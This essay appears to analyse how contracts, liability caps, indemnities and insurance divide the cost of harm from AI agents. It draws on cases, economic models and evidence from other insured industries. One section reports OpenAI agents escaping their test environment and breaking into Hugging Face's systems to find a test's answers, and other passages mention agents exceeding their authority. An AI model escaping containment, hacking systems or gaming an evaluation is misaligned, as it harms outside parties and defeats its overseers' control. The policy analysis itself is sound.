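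Negotiated contracts might be better evidence of how suppliers and customers divide liability than the standard terms are. Clifford Chance says that customers that spend heavily, or have a valuable wider relationship with the supplier, may be able to negotiate a higher cap and broader warranties. Buyers of off-the-shelf agents often can't. In February 2026 the firm predicted that suppliers would offer better terms as more businesses adopted agents, as they had in the early years of subscription software. But when OpenAI added a section on agents to its terms later that year, it gave customers more responsibilities and kept the 12-month cap.

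## Indemnities and losses to people outside the contract

Anthropic and OpenAI exclude indemnities from their 12-month liability caps, so one successful indemnity claim can cost either company many times what the customer paid. But developers' indemnities mostly cover intellectual property. Customers also indemnify developers, which can pass the loss back to the deployer when an agent harms someone else.

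### Copyright promises

Suppose a retailer pays $200,000 a year for an agent that writes its product descriptions. A publisher wins $2 million from the retailer by showing that the agent copied the publisher's catalog. With an ordinary liability cap of 12 months' fees, the developer would owe the retailer at most $200,000. If the contract includes a copyright indemnity that is exempt from the cap, the developer owes the full $2 million and usually the retailer's defense costs too.

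Anthropic's commercial terms include an indemnity of this kind, which covers both a customer's paid use of the service and the outputs. OpenAI began offering one for outputs in late 2023. These indemnities make commercial sense because a customer can't check what a model learned from, and a developer that picked the training data can judge the risk better.

The same developer therefore bears all of a $2 million copyright loss but only $200,000 of a $2 million loss from a corrupted order system. For each dollar of loss prevented, a filter that catches copied text saves the developer ten times as much as training the model to stop before a destructive command. No developer appears to have published figures showing whether safety budgets reflect this difference.

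### Keeping the filters on

These indemnities have exclusions. When OpenAI introduced its indemnity for outputs, it excluded customers who had switched off or ignored its filtering and safety features, and those who knew or should have known that an output was likely to infringe. Anthropic excludes claims that arise from the customer changing an output or combining it with other technology.

An indemnity that applies only if the deployer keeps the filters on gives it a strong incentive to do so. Suppose the filters cost the retailer $10,000 a year by blocking some useful text, and reduce the chance of the $2 million claim from 3% to 1%. With an unconditional indemnity, the retailer saves $10,000 by turning them off, while the developer's expected cost rises by $40,000. With the condition, turning them off saves the retailer $10,000 but exposes it to an expected loss of $60,000, so it leaves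 them on. The condition is a contractual version of Shavell's proposal to deny compensation to victims who did not take reasonable care.

The condition doesn't encourage precautions it leaves out. An editor who could halve the remaining risk for $5,000 a year would prevent $10,000 of expected losses, but the retailer would pay the editor and the developer would get the benefit. Checking can even hurt the retailer, because an editor who notices a resemblance gives the developer grounds to refuse the claim. Buyers of warranty insurance face the same problem when their own investigation turns up a fault. OpenAI's "should have known" wording reduces the advantage of staying ignorant, but a court would have to decide what a careful retailer ought to have noticed.

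Vague conditions also reduce how much the developer expects to pay. A programmer who accepts code from an agent nearly always edits it and adds it to an existing program. Anthropic's exclusions apply only to the extent that the edit or the combination gave rise to the claim, which leaves the parties much to dispute. A developer that expects to avoid paying half of these claims has half the financial incentive to prevent them.

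### Indemnities that customers give

Anysphere's business customers agree to indemnify it against third-party claims arising from use that breaches the contract. OpenAI's business terms have also required customers to indemnify it for claims about applications they build on its models. These applications include agents, so an agent vendor may have to indemnify OpenAI even if the vendor complied with the terms.

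An indemnity that covers only the deployer's breaches can still cover a lot if the contract requires a lot of the deployer. OpenAI's terms for its autonomous agents require customers to set suitable limits and review what the agents do. After an accident, a developer can usually argue that the limits were unsuitable or the review inadequate. If the indemnity covers breaches of those duties, the deployer may have to pay for an accident that the developer could also have prevented by training the agent better.

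The deployer's indemnity may be uncapped, since most of the AI vendors' contracts in Mack's data did not cap the customer's liability. In practice, the deployer's assets often limit how much the developer can recover. Courts may also refuse to read an indemnity as covering the developer's own negligence unless it clearly says so.

### A flooded laboratory

A property company pays an agent vendor $200,000 a year to run the heating and water systems in its buildings. The vendor is new and has paid its model provider $50,000 over the past 12 months. One night the agent overrides a pressure limit, a pipe bursts, and the water destroys $10 million of equipment in the laboratory next door. The laboratory has no contract with any of the three companies. Nobody is insured, and each supplier's contract has a 12-month cap. (The example is invented.)

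The laboratory sues the property company, wins, and collects $10 million. The property company then claims against the vendor. The vendor's copyright indemnity doesn't cover flood damage, so the property company has to rely on negligence or a broken promise about performance, and it recovers at most $200,000. The vendor in turn recovers at most $50,000 from the model provider. The vendor and the model provider, which built the agent, together bear at most 2% of the loss, and the model provider's share is at most 0.5%.

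The result changes if the property company cannot pay, or if the laboratory sues the vendor instead. The table assumes that every claim succeeds up to its cap, that the vendor can pay what it owes, and that the laboratory is the only creditor.

| Whom the laboratory sues | Laboratory bears | Deployer bears | Vendor bears | Model provider bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer, which can pay in full | $0 | $9.8 million | $150,000 | $50,000 |
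| Deployer, which has only $3 million | $6.8 million | $3 million | $150,000 | $50,000 |
| Vendor; deployer kept to its contract | $0 | $0 | $9.95 million | $50,000 |
| Vendor; deployer broke its contract and can pay in full | $0 | $10 million | $0 | $0 |
| Vendor; deployer broke its contract and has only $3 million | $0 | $3 million | $6.95 million | $50,000 |

The caps limit the vendor's liability most when the laboratory sues the deployer. Under the accident curve used earlier, a vendor that expects to bear $150,000 would spend nothing on safety, and the chance of a failure would stay at 10%. If it expected to bear $6.95 million, it would spend about $249,000 and reduce the chance to 2.9%. A deployer with few assets can therefore give the vendor more reason to be careful, if victims can recover directly from the vendor.

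That proviso can change how much the vendor spends. If the laboratory had only a one-in-four chance of winning against the vendor, and otherwise could collect only from the deployer with $3 million, the vendor would expect to bear about $1.85 million. That is below the $2 million threshold on the accident curve, so the vendor would again spend nothing.

The model provider bears very little in every row because the laboratory never sues it. If the laboratory sued the provider successfully and the vendor had $1 million, the provider would owe $10 million and could recover only $1 million from the vendor, even with a full indemnity. To win, the laboratory would have to persuade a court that the supplier of a general-purpose model should be liable for how a vendor connected it to a building's plumbing.

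### Suing the vendor instead of the employer

The most closely watched attempt to hold a developer liable, rather than the deployer, concerns hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's platform, and all of them rejected him. The rejections often arrived within minutes (Chang, 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*). In February 2023, Mobley sued Workday but none of the employers.

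Federal discrimination law applies to employers and their agents, meaning anyone who acts on an employer's behalf, so Workday could be covered whether or not its screening tool is an "AI agent". According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court declined to treat Workday as an employment agency because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But the court accepted that Workday could be an agent, because its customers had plausibly handed it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing applicants. The law firm FMG Law reports that a further ruling in June 2026 let disability claims proceed on the theory that the software relied on signs of disability, such as gaps in employment. None of these rulings decided whether the software discriminated.

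Workday's contracts with employers can't cap what an applicant recovers. Direct claims against a vendor can also combine losses from many deployers. If 1,000 employers each wrongly rejected 1,000 applicants, and each applicant was owed $100, each employer would face claims of $100,000, which might be too little for a lawyer to pursue. The vendor would face claims of $100 million. SGR Law's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire* says that the proposed class could include millions of applicants and that the court has ordered Workday to hand over its customer list.

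The list could also help one party shift the cost to another. SGR Law expects disputes over indemnification and follow-on claims against the employers. Workday might argue that an employer should pay because it chose the settings, while an employer might argue that Workday designed the software. The lawsuit will determine whether applicants can hold Workday liable, but the contracts will still influence who ultimately pays.

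Mobley's route is available only where a statute extends an employer's duties to its agents and a customer has delegated a decision that the statute regulates. The flooded laboratory could not use it and would have to rely on ordinary negligence or product liability.

### When provider and customers bargain over safety

The flood example holds the contracts fixed, but companies could renegotiate their fees if one of them became liable for more. Tsoy models this with one provider and several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use the provider's model to answer customers. The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each firm then negotiates a fee with the provider, decides how much training to add, and chooses how much to sell. In the basic version, accidents cost the firms money but not the provider.

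The provider pays for its safety training before the bargaining starts, so its fees capture only part of the gain from a safer model. With a flat subscription fee, its share of the gain equals its bargaining power, φ (a number between 0 and 1). As long as the firms also train, the provider collects only φ^(1/(1−ρ)) of the safety data that would maximize the industry's total profit, where ρ measures how well general training carries over to a firm's own task. If φ and ρ are both one half, it collects a quarter of that data. It collects even less if it charges by the token, the unit of text that models process, because per-token fees make the firms use the model less.

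In Tsoy's model, firms that do some of their own training make up the provider's shortfall exactly. The AI ends up just as safe, but several firms have each paid for work that the provider could have done once. Competition also drives these firms to spend more than would maximize the industry's profit, because a safer firm takes customers from its rivals. The shortfall causes extra accidents only when the firms have stopped training and rely on the provider. Many deployers of agents, like PocketOS, seem closer to this case because they cannot retrain the AI.

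Tsoy then assumes the provider is liable for accidents. The provider now has a direct reason to invest in safety, because safer models reduce its own costs. But some accidents will happen however much anyone spends on safety, and paying for them reduces the profit available from using AI. A less profitable product sells in smaller quantities, which lowers the return on safety work.

In the model, the incentive to invest depends on the industry's margin multiplied by the accident costs that training can reduce. Suppose the margin is 50 cents per unit sold and the avoidable accident cost is 2 cents, which gives 50 × 2 = 100. New liability then adds 1 cent of avoidable cost and 1 cent of unavoidable cost. The unavoidable cost lowers the margin to 49 cents, but the result rises to 49 × 3 = 147, so the incentive grows by nearly half. If the added unavoidable cost were 20 cents instead, the result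 would be 30 × 3 = 90, and investment would fall. Liability for harm that nobody knows how to prevent can therefore reduce investment in safety, at least in a market like this one.

If the law instead only moves existing liability from the firms to the provider, the provider raises its fee by the amount of its new liability, and safety investment and everyone's profits stay the same. This result depends on the provider and each firm bargaining over the firm's safety work as well as the fee, and on everyone knowing the risks. It matches the earlier case in which customers see the whole difference in safety (t equals one), so it makes no difference which side of the contract bears the loss.

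Making the provider liable for a third party's otherwise uncompensated loss adds a cost that the parties to the contract had previously ignored. In Tsoy's model, this raises investment unless too much of the cost is unavoidable.

These results concern lower-impact errors, such as toxic replies or unqualified advice, not catastrophes. The result about passing liability on would also not hold for a loss large enough to bankrupt the provider, because the provider would no longer expect to pay all of it.

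*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models one company that creates a general-purpose AI and another that adapts it for a specialized use. The two agree in advance how to divide the revenue. In this model, a weak safety standard for the specialist alone can leave the final product less safe than no standard at all. One plausible reason is that the creator does less because it knows the specialist must meet the minimum, and the specialist then does no more than that. Suitable standards for both companies lead to more safety and better performance than regulating neither or only one.

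In Tsoy's model, by contrast, a minimum standard on either side never reduces safety investment, although a strict one may drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy attributes the disagreement to the earlier paper's simpler treatment of safety costs, competition and bargaining. Neither model has been tested against data on actual AI companies, so it is hard to know which is more reliable. In both models, however, a provider's safety work depends on what happens further down the chain, which is a reason to doubt that assigning all responsibility to the deployer leaves the provider's effort unchanged.

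### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal OpenAI test of their hacking ability. OpenAI (2026) confirmed on July 21 that its models were responsible and had been looking for the test's answers. It had run the test without the safeguards that normally stop its models from doing high-risk cyber work. OpenAI later said the agents had also got into four accounts on other companies' services.

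OpenAI was testing its own models, so this loss involved no deployer and no customer to indemnify OpenAI. The caps in its customer contracts also did not limit what it might owe Hugging Face. The break-in closely resembles Trout's example of a model that commits cybercrimes during testing.

Hugging Face bore the cost of its own response. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff worked "around the clock" and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. The company has not said how much this cost. Carrier Management wrote that the incident, like similar ones at Anthropic and Meta, caused no reported damage, so the known loss is mainly staff time and disruption.

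OpenAI's own costs were probably larger. By early August it had used 3 million hours of computing on specialized chips to investigate. Experts interviewed for *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) valued this at $4 million to $15 million, although OpenAI may have taken the computing from its existing research budget. An OpenAI engineer said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". Forlini points out that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a strong reason to look trustworthy.

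Hugging Face also wanted the full records of what the agents had done and $100 million of computing, but OpenAI had agreed to neither by July 27, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026). The $100 million was for building cyber defenses for Hugging Face's users, so it is weak evidence of how much Hugging Face lost. Four days later, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, described "good conversations" with OpenAI. When asked about going to court, he said "We don't want to" and explained that a startup of about 200 people lacked the legal resources and the will, according to *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million* (Novak, 2026). The two companies do not appear to have announced any payment since.

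Money may soon be less of an obstacle. According to Nusca's *Nvidia buys Hugging Face, OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Nvidia agreed in September to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. But Nvidia sells chips to OpenAI and has its own reasons to avoid a dispute.

An insurer might be more willing to sue. Whether Hugging Face's cyber policy covers the break-in depends on how the policy defines the event that triggers payment, according to Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage*. If the insurer paid, it could sue OpenAI to recover the money through subrogation, probably without the kind of cap that would limit a claim by a deployer's insurer.

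The first known lawsuit over the break-in came from an outsider, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. On September 29, it asked a California court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without permission. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the suit does not seek damages and that Hugging Face is not a party. The complaint cites a state law that prevents a company from arguing in its defense that its AI acted on its own. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit". A court order could force the company to spend more on containing its agents, but it would not shift any of Hugging Face's loss to OpenAI.

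OpenAI had no contract shielding it from Hugging Face, and it still missed chances to prevent the break-in. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that it had seen models escaping their test environment in late May and had let the evaluation continue. Delangue told Forlini that constantly checking agents' logs "sounds like 101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI may have expected that few victims would sue, which would make its actual share of the loss small regardless of its legal liability. Or it may have misjudged the danger, in which case greater liability would have helped only if it had led someone to examine the risk more closely.

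## Evidence from other insured industries

An insurer that must pay for a company's accidents has good reason to examine dangers the company may have misjudged, but being insured gives the company less reason to examine them itself. Researchers have tried to measure these effects among drivers, gas stations and oil producers. Cyber insurance is the closest case to AI agents, but most of the evidence there is about what insurers asked of their customers rather than whether breaches became rarer.

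### Do insurers make their customers safer?

In *Outsourcing Regulation*, Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argue that insurers often regulate safety, sometimes better than the government does. Insurers see claims from many customers, so they can learn which precautions work. They can charge careful customers less, refuse careless ones, write safety codes and pay for research. Competition encourages this, because an insurer that prevents losses can offer a lower price. Ben-Shahar and Logue accept that an insurer's interests sometimes differ from society's.

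*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) gives the example of workplace injuries in the United States. American law made employers liable for these injuries in the 1910s. Insurers' inspectors and engineers then worked to reduce them, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. This is weak evidence that insurance itself made workplaces safer, because the insurance came with a new liability and factories changed in many other ways over those 19 years.

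Skeptics reply that insurers mostly offset carelessness that insurance has caused. Suppose a factory has 10 accidents a year without insurance and 15 with it. If the insurer's inspections reduce the number to 12, they prevent three accidents, but the factory is still more dangerous than it was without insurance. Skeptics also have examples of outright failure, some of them listed in Trout's 2025 paper. Insurers have underpriced risks to win market share and have encouraged customers to avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information.

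### The starting point matters

Trout compares, in each case, the care lost to moral hazard with the care gained from insurers' pricing and monitoring. The result depends on how careful companies would be without insurance. If a company already bears the full cost of its accidents and judges the risks correctly, an insurer cannot improve on its level of care. An insurer has more room to improve care if the company has few assets, expects a government bailout or underestimates rare disasters.

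In the earlier example of a $10 million failure, a developer with $3 million in assets and no insurance spends $81,000 on safety. Suppose the law requires it to buy full cover, and its premium reflects a fraction s of any change in the expected loss. The developer then acts as if it bore s × $10 million. It spends $183,000 if s is 50%, but nothing if s is 20%. Insurance makes this developer safer only if s is more than 30%. A developer that could pay the whole $10 million already spends $322,000 without insurance, so insurance makes it less safe unless s is 100%.

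Insurers can also take precautions themselves. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that crash-tests cars and publishes ratings. Trout points out that three big insurers with 80% of the market could organize this far more easily than hundreds of millions of drivers could. However, insurers rarely cooperate in this way.

Trout expects insurance to help most with rare, very large accidents that harm third parties, where market pressure is weak and managers tend to neglect the danger. Trout thinks leading AI companies have several of the weak incentives that insurers could correct.

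### Drivers who had to buy insurance

From 1970 onward, most American states made drivers buy insurance to cover people they might injure. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, used these laws to look for moral hazard in data from 1970 to 1998. They isolated the change in insurance that came from the new laws, because dangerous roads may affect who buys insurance, and this would bias a direct comparison of places with many and few uninsured drivers. They also allowed for lasting differences between states and for national trends.

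The laws reduced the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from about 12.9%. Cohen and Dehejia estimated that each one-point fall increased traffic deaths by about 2%. This implies that a typical law raised deaths by roughly 5%.

But when they measured the effect of the laws on deaths directly, they found no clear increase. The estimate was slightly negative for the whole period and slightly positive for a four-year window around each law, and neither result was statistically significant. They attribute this to more careful driving by people who remained uninsured, now illegally, which hid some of the effect. That is plausible, but the main finding still depends on the statistical method. An earlier study by Derrig and colleagues found no significant effect on death rates.

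*On the Road Again* used state data from 1982 to 2006 to examine the minimum insurance drivers had to buy. States that raised the minimum had higher traffic death rates, other things being equal. This supports the moral hazard explanation, although it is an association and states did not choose their minimums at random.

Cohen and Dehejia's other result concerns a policy closer to a liability cap. By 1975, 16 states had adopted "no-fault" systems, in which a driver's own insurer pays for the driver's injuries and the driver has only a limited right to sue whoever caused the accident. Compared with compulsory insurance alone, these limits on lawsuits increased traffic deaths by about 6%. Earlier studies conflicted, and one found the opposite effect. Cohen and Dehejia argue that those studies had failed to separate the effect of the limits from that of the compulsory insurance that usually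 came with them.

### Michigan's underground fuel tanks

The best-measured case of insurance increasing care concerns gas stations. Their underground tanks corrode and can leak fuel into drinking water. In the late 1980s, new federal rules required tank owners to show that they could pay for a cleanup. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana each set up a state fund to cover leaks. Owners paid a flat fee, typically about $100 per tank a year, and a fuel tax provided most of the money. An owner with a rusting 30-year-old tank paid the same fee as one with a new fiberglass tank.

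Michigan's fund ran out of money, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance. Illinois had the same problem but raised its fuel tax and kept its fund. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared leaks in the three states before and after Michigan's change.

| State | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
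|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois (state fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana (state fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules were phasing out the worst tanks. But Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's, or 23% of Michigan's original rate. Yin and colleagues calculate that Michigan avoided more than 3,000 leaks over eight years, saving about $400 million in cleanup costs.

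The size of the effect depends on how one uses Illinois as a benchmark. Michigan started with more leaks, so it had more room to improve. A more cautious calculation therefore assumes that Michigan's rate would otherwise have fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, to 3.5 per 100 sites. The actual rate was 27% below that, which is still a large effect and amounts to about 2,000 avoided leaks.

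Owners acted because replacing old tanks lowered their premiums. One large insurer charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. An owner who replaced three 25-year-old tanks could save about $3,300 in premiums that year. Doing the work a year early cost roughly $2,700, mainly in interest, which was less than the savings. An owner in Illinois faced the same cost but saved nothing on insurance.

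About half of Michigan's extra improvement came from stations that stayed open throughout the period, and the other half from stations that closed. Michigan did not close more stations overall than Illinois, but the ones it closed had leaked more.

Adverse selection cannot easily explain these results, because every owner needed cover and the state funds were so cheap that practically everyone used them. Yin and colleagues thought it unlikely that Michigan's owners hid leaks to avoid higher premiums, because the penalty for not reporting a leak was $11,000 a day and inspectors checked the ground whenever an owner removed a tank.

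The study compares private insurance with a flat-fee fund, so it shows the benefit of pricing by risk, but not that private insurance makes owners more careful than having no insurance. *Can environmental insurance succeed where other strategies fail?* argues that it can make them more careful, since small firms may escape fines by going bankrupt and regulators cannot monitor every tank.

### Oil producers that could walk away

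Texas provides better evidence on bankruptcy. A small oil company that pollutes land or abandons a well can go bankrupt and leave the state with the bill. A 2001 law required producers to buy private insurance for damage that their own assets could not cover. According to the American Economic Association, insurers based the price on a company's ability to pay and its safety record.

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, compared how small and large producers responded to the law. Large producers are a useful comparison because they already had enough assets to pay for most damage, so the law should have changed little for them. Small producers' environmental records improved substantially, and they produced less. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records.

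Safety therefore improved partly because the more dangerous companies did less business. Some high-cost drilling also stopped, and Boomhower thinks its harm to society may have exceeded its value. A similar rule for AI agents could drive out young vendors with few assets. This could make the industry safer even if the remaining vendors changed nothing, but only if the vendors that left were riskier than those that took over their customers.

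Such a rule also has to require enough cover. *Managing Environmental Liability*, from the research group Resources for the Future, compared the bonds that states require from oil and gas producers with the cost of plugging abandoned wells. In 11 of 13 states, the bonds were too small to pay for plugging the average well.

### Learning from anesthesia claims

Insurers can also reduce harm by sharing claims data. One hospital may see too few anesthesia deaths to notice a pattern, but an insurer receives claims from many hospitals. In the 1980s, American anesthesiologists began pooling malpractice insurers' files in the Closed Claims Project to look for recurring causes of injury.

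In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) credit the project with safer practices that contributed to a sharp fall in deaths and made insurance easier to get. Several of them work for insurers or brokers, which have a commercial interest in that conclusion. The project had no comparison group of anesthesiologists who worked without its findings, and monitoring equipment improved during the same period, so it cannot show how many lives those findings saved. It is still good evidence that insurers' files can contain useful safety lessons.

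The project could be useful without changing anyone's premium. Doctors whose insurance paid every claim in full could still learn from it, and most doctors presumably want to prevent patient deaths whatever their insurance covers. Moral hazard matters less when people fail to take a precaution only because they don't know about it.

### What cyber insurers asked for

Cyber insurance pays for losses from hacking and other computer incidents. The computer systems it covers resemble AI agents in that they change quickly, companies often keep their failures private, and many customers rely on the same few suppliers. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) conclude that cyber insurers largely failed to reduce their customers' risk in more than two decades of trying.

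Insurers usually assessed customers with a long questionnaire. A company might truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, but insurers often could not tell from the form whether the company had set it up properly. Because insurers could not measure security well, they based most premiums on a company's revenue or industry.

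Such a premium gives a company little reason to improve. Suppose a company expects to lose $100,000 a year to attacks and its policy pays 90% of each loss. A $30,000 upgrade would halve the expected loss, saving $50,000 overall. Unless the premium falls, however, the company saves only $5,000, so it has no financial reason to buy the upgrade. The insurer gets the other $45,000.

Better assessments were possible, but brokers and customers wanted a quick process, and an insurer that asked for too much could lose business to a rival. Many insurers therefore kept their questionnaires. Warranty insurers faced similar pressure when they competed to insure company sales.

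An insurer could instead have refused cover to any company without the upgrade. Many insurers required common protections, such as firewalls and encryption, but they often lacked good evidence about which ones worked best. Until recently, American companies had to report few incidents other than breaches of personal data, so insurers had little data to learn from. Attackers also kept changing their methods. In 2019 and 2020, a wave of ransomware, in which attackers lock a company's files and demand payment, surprised insurers, who then doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

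Trout (2026) argues that cyber insurance has since improved. Insurers now continuously scan customers' systems for weaknesses and get information from the cloud companies that host those systems. They also broadly agree on requiring some protections, including multi-factor authentication and software that monitors individual computers for signs of an attack. Three months earlier, Schwarcz and Wolff wrote that many insurers still relied on questionnaires. Both accounts can be true if some insurers have changed much faster than others.

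Required protections solve the problem in the example, since the company has to buy the upgrade to keep its insurance. But a company has no reason to do more than the insurer requires unless doing so lowers its premium. Scans also probably detect outdated servers more easily than careless password handling.

### Did breaches become rarer?

Neither Schwarcz and Wolff nor Trout compares the number of breaches at similar insured and uninsured companies. They therefore disagree mostly about whether insurers' methods ought to work.

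Trout notes that cyber insurance is profitable, with claims well controlled relative to premiums. This shows that insurers can price the risk across all their customers, but not that they have reduced it. If an insurer collects $50 million in premiums and pays $40 million in claims, its ratio of claims to premiums is 80%. If it then doubles its prices while its customers and claims stay the same, the ratio falls to 40% even though no breaches have been prevented.

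Trout also argues that even crude premiums can limit risk. A company usually pays more as it grows, so insurance discourages it from expanding a dangerous activity. For an AI developer, a premium based on the number of deployers might slow a risky launch. But the developer would pay the same whether it tested its agent for a day or a month.

Adverse selection would distort a simple comparison of insured and uninsured companies, but comparing customers by renewal date might be a better test. If an insurer starts to require a protection in January, customers whose policies renew that month must adopt it almost a year before those whose policies renew in December. The two groups should otherwise be similar. If the January group suffered fewer breaches during the year, that would be good evidence that the requirement worked. Insurers have the records for such a study if they note which protections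 each customer had when an attack succeeded.

### When lawyers control the investigation

Records of data breaches often omit which protections were missing, and lawyers are one reason. In an American lawsuit, the other side can demand many of a company's internal records, but the company can generally withhold confidential communications with its lawyers under legal privilege. After a breach, an insurer may supply a lawyer to oversee the technical investigation. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, these lawyers sometimes do not want anyone to record the missing protections, because customers whose data was stolen could use that record in court.

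The insurer then cannot learn from the claim which protections to require, and the company may not learn either. Trout, who is otherwise more optimistic about insurers, agrees that their lawyers sometimes stop outside investigators from sharing findings even with the company that was attacked. Trout's 2025 paper cites *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, by Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods, as evidence that insurers have sometimes used legal tactics to help customers escape liability.

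This can make sense for an insurer even if it makes everyone less safe. Suppose a written report would help the company prevent $200,000 of future losses but add $500,000 to what it expects to pay in a lawsuit. An insurer that covers both would expect to save $300,000 if there were no report. But the $500,000 is compensation that victims would have received, so withholding the report only shifts that cost to them, and the preventable $200,000 of losses still occurs.

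The Closed Claims Project avoided much of this conflict because it studied claims after the legal disputes ended. That is harder to do in cybersecurity, where a lesson may be out of date by the time a lawsuit finishes. The delay would be an even bigger problem for AI agents, whose developers may replace the underlying model several times before a court rules.

Cyber insurers now have a shared incident database, CyberAcuView, which Trout and colleagues recommend as a model for AI. Trout also credits laws that require companies to disclose breaches. When a company cannot keep a breach secret, its insurer gains less by hiding the cause and has more reason to prevent the next one. Schwarcz and Wolff agree that disclosure helps, and think American regulators lost 20 years by leaving insurers to collect the data themselves.

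### When insurance increased care

The measured cases differ in what the insured parties stood to lose beforehand and in what their insurers could check.

| Insured party | Position without this insurance | What insurers could check | Effect on care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan tank owners | A flat-fee state fund paid for leaks | Age and type of tank, past leaks | More care |
| Small Texas oil producers | Bankruptcy limited what they could lose | Assets and safety record | More care |
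| Newly insured drivers | They were liable, though some had few assets | Little of how a person drives each day | Probably less care |
| Companies with cyber insurance | They bore their own losses | Mostly questionnaires, more recently scans | Unknown |

Tank owners and small oil producers took more care when three conditions were all met. They had little to lose under the old arrangement, the law required even the riskiest of them to have cover, and the price depended on facts an insurer could check cheaply. The tank study shows how much the price matters, because owners had cover both before and after the arrangement changed.

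Like the oil producers, drivers had to buy insurance, and many had too little money to pay for a serious injury. But an insurer cannot watch how a person drives, and a premium based on past accidents only partly rewards careful driving. Drivers' concern for their own safety does not seem to have made up for this.

One policy can also encourage some precautions and discourage others. A company that needs multi-factor authentication to keep its cyber insurance will install it. The same company may put off a slower job, such as removing old accounts that can still access customer records, because its insurer never asks about them and will pay most of the cost if an attacker uses one.

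## Insurance for AI agents

Most of the insurance that would pay for an AI agent's mistakes is in policies that never mention AI, mainly cyber, professional liability and general liability policies. As of March 2026, this "silent" cover made up more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents, according to Trout and colleagues. An insurer that doesn't realize it covers agents won't ask which agent a business uses or charge more for a dangerous one. Insurers have begun to address this by excluding AI from some policies and selling others that explicitly cover it.

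### Silent cover and exclusions

A bookkeeping firm's professional liability policy covers errors in its work. If an AI agent files clients' tax returns at the wrong rates, the policy may well pay, because it does not require a person to have made the error. Trout notes that courts tend to side with the policyholder when the wording is ambiguous.

Insurers may not realize how much risk they have taken on. In one survey, nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey of businesses, only one in five had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, so together they are only weak evidence that insurers underestimate the risk. Meanwhile, American consumers filed about 800 AI-related lawsuits in 2025, up 140% in a year.

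The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, responded with optional clauses, effective January 2026, that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Several insurers, including W. R. Berkley and Cincinnati Financial, have filed their own exclusions, and state regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms. The standard definition covers any system that learns from data and can create content, so it treats a chatbot that drafts a letter the same as an agent that sends money. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) shows that exclusions were still spreading in October.

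An exclusion can restore some of the incentive that silent cover removed, because a deployer that has to pay for its agent's mistakes has a reason to prefer a safer agent. But the deployer may be unable to pay when the agent harms someone else.

Some insurers now sell the missing cover, either as an add-on to an existing policy, often with a low limit, or as a standalone policy with a limit of up to $50 million. Trout and colleagues estimate that the largest deployments will need ten to a hundred times as much. The start-up Harbor, which raised $10 million in October, wants to monitor a company's agents, block bad actions before they happen and insure the remaining risk. This would prevent some losses directly, but blocking an action at one business would not improve the underlying model.

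### Cowbell's policy for small businesses

In November 2026, the insurer Cowbell launched a standalone policy for small and medium-sized American businesses that let AI agents act for them. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) describes the policy's main terms.

| Feature | Cowbell's policy |
|---|---|
| Who buys it | Deployers |
| What triggers payment | An "AI Incident", such as an agent exceeding its authority, acting without a required approval, exposing data or producing unsafe output |
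| The deployer's own losses | Investigating and containing the incident, correcting bad output, some lost payments, runaway usage charges |
| Claims by other people | Legal costs and damages for discrimination, copyright infringement, injury or property damage |
| What the insurer assesses | How the business monitors its agents, how much authority they have and what controls govern them |

Bacudo does not state the policy's limit, retention or exclusions, so it is unclear how much of a large loss Cowbell would cover. Cowbell sells the policy on a "non-admitted" basis, which generally means that state regulators do not have to approve its wording and prices, so the terms may differ from one customer to the next.

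Ordinary cyber policies tend to be written for intrusions, so one might not have covered the deletion at PocketOS. The trigger seems to cover it, because the deletion looks like an agent exceeding its authority. It is less certain that Cowbell would have paid for the days PocketOS spent rebuilding bookings, because the costs Bacudo lists do not clearly include that work.

All three things Cowbell assesses are about the deployer. A business that adds an approval step before payments may get a better price, but nothing in Bacudo's account suggests that it would pay less for choosing an agent whose developer trained it more carefully.

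### How the developer can end up paying nothing

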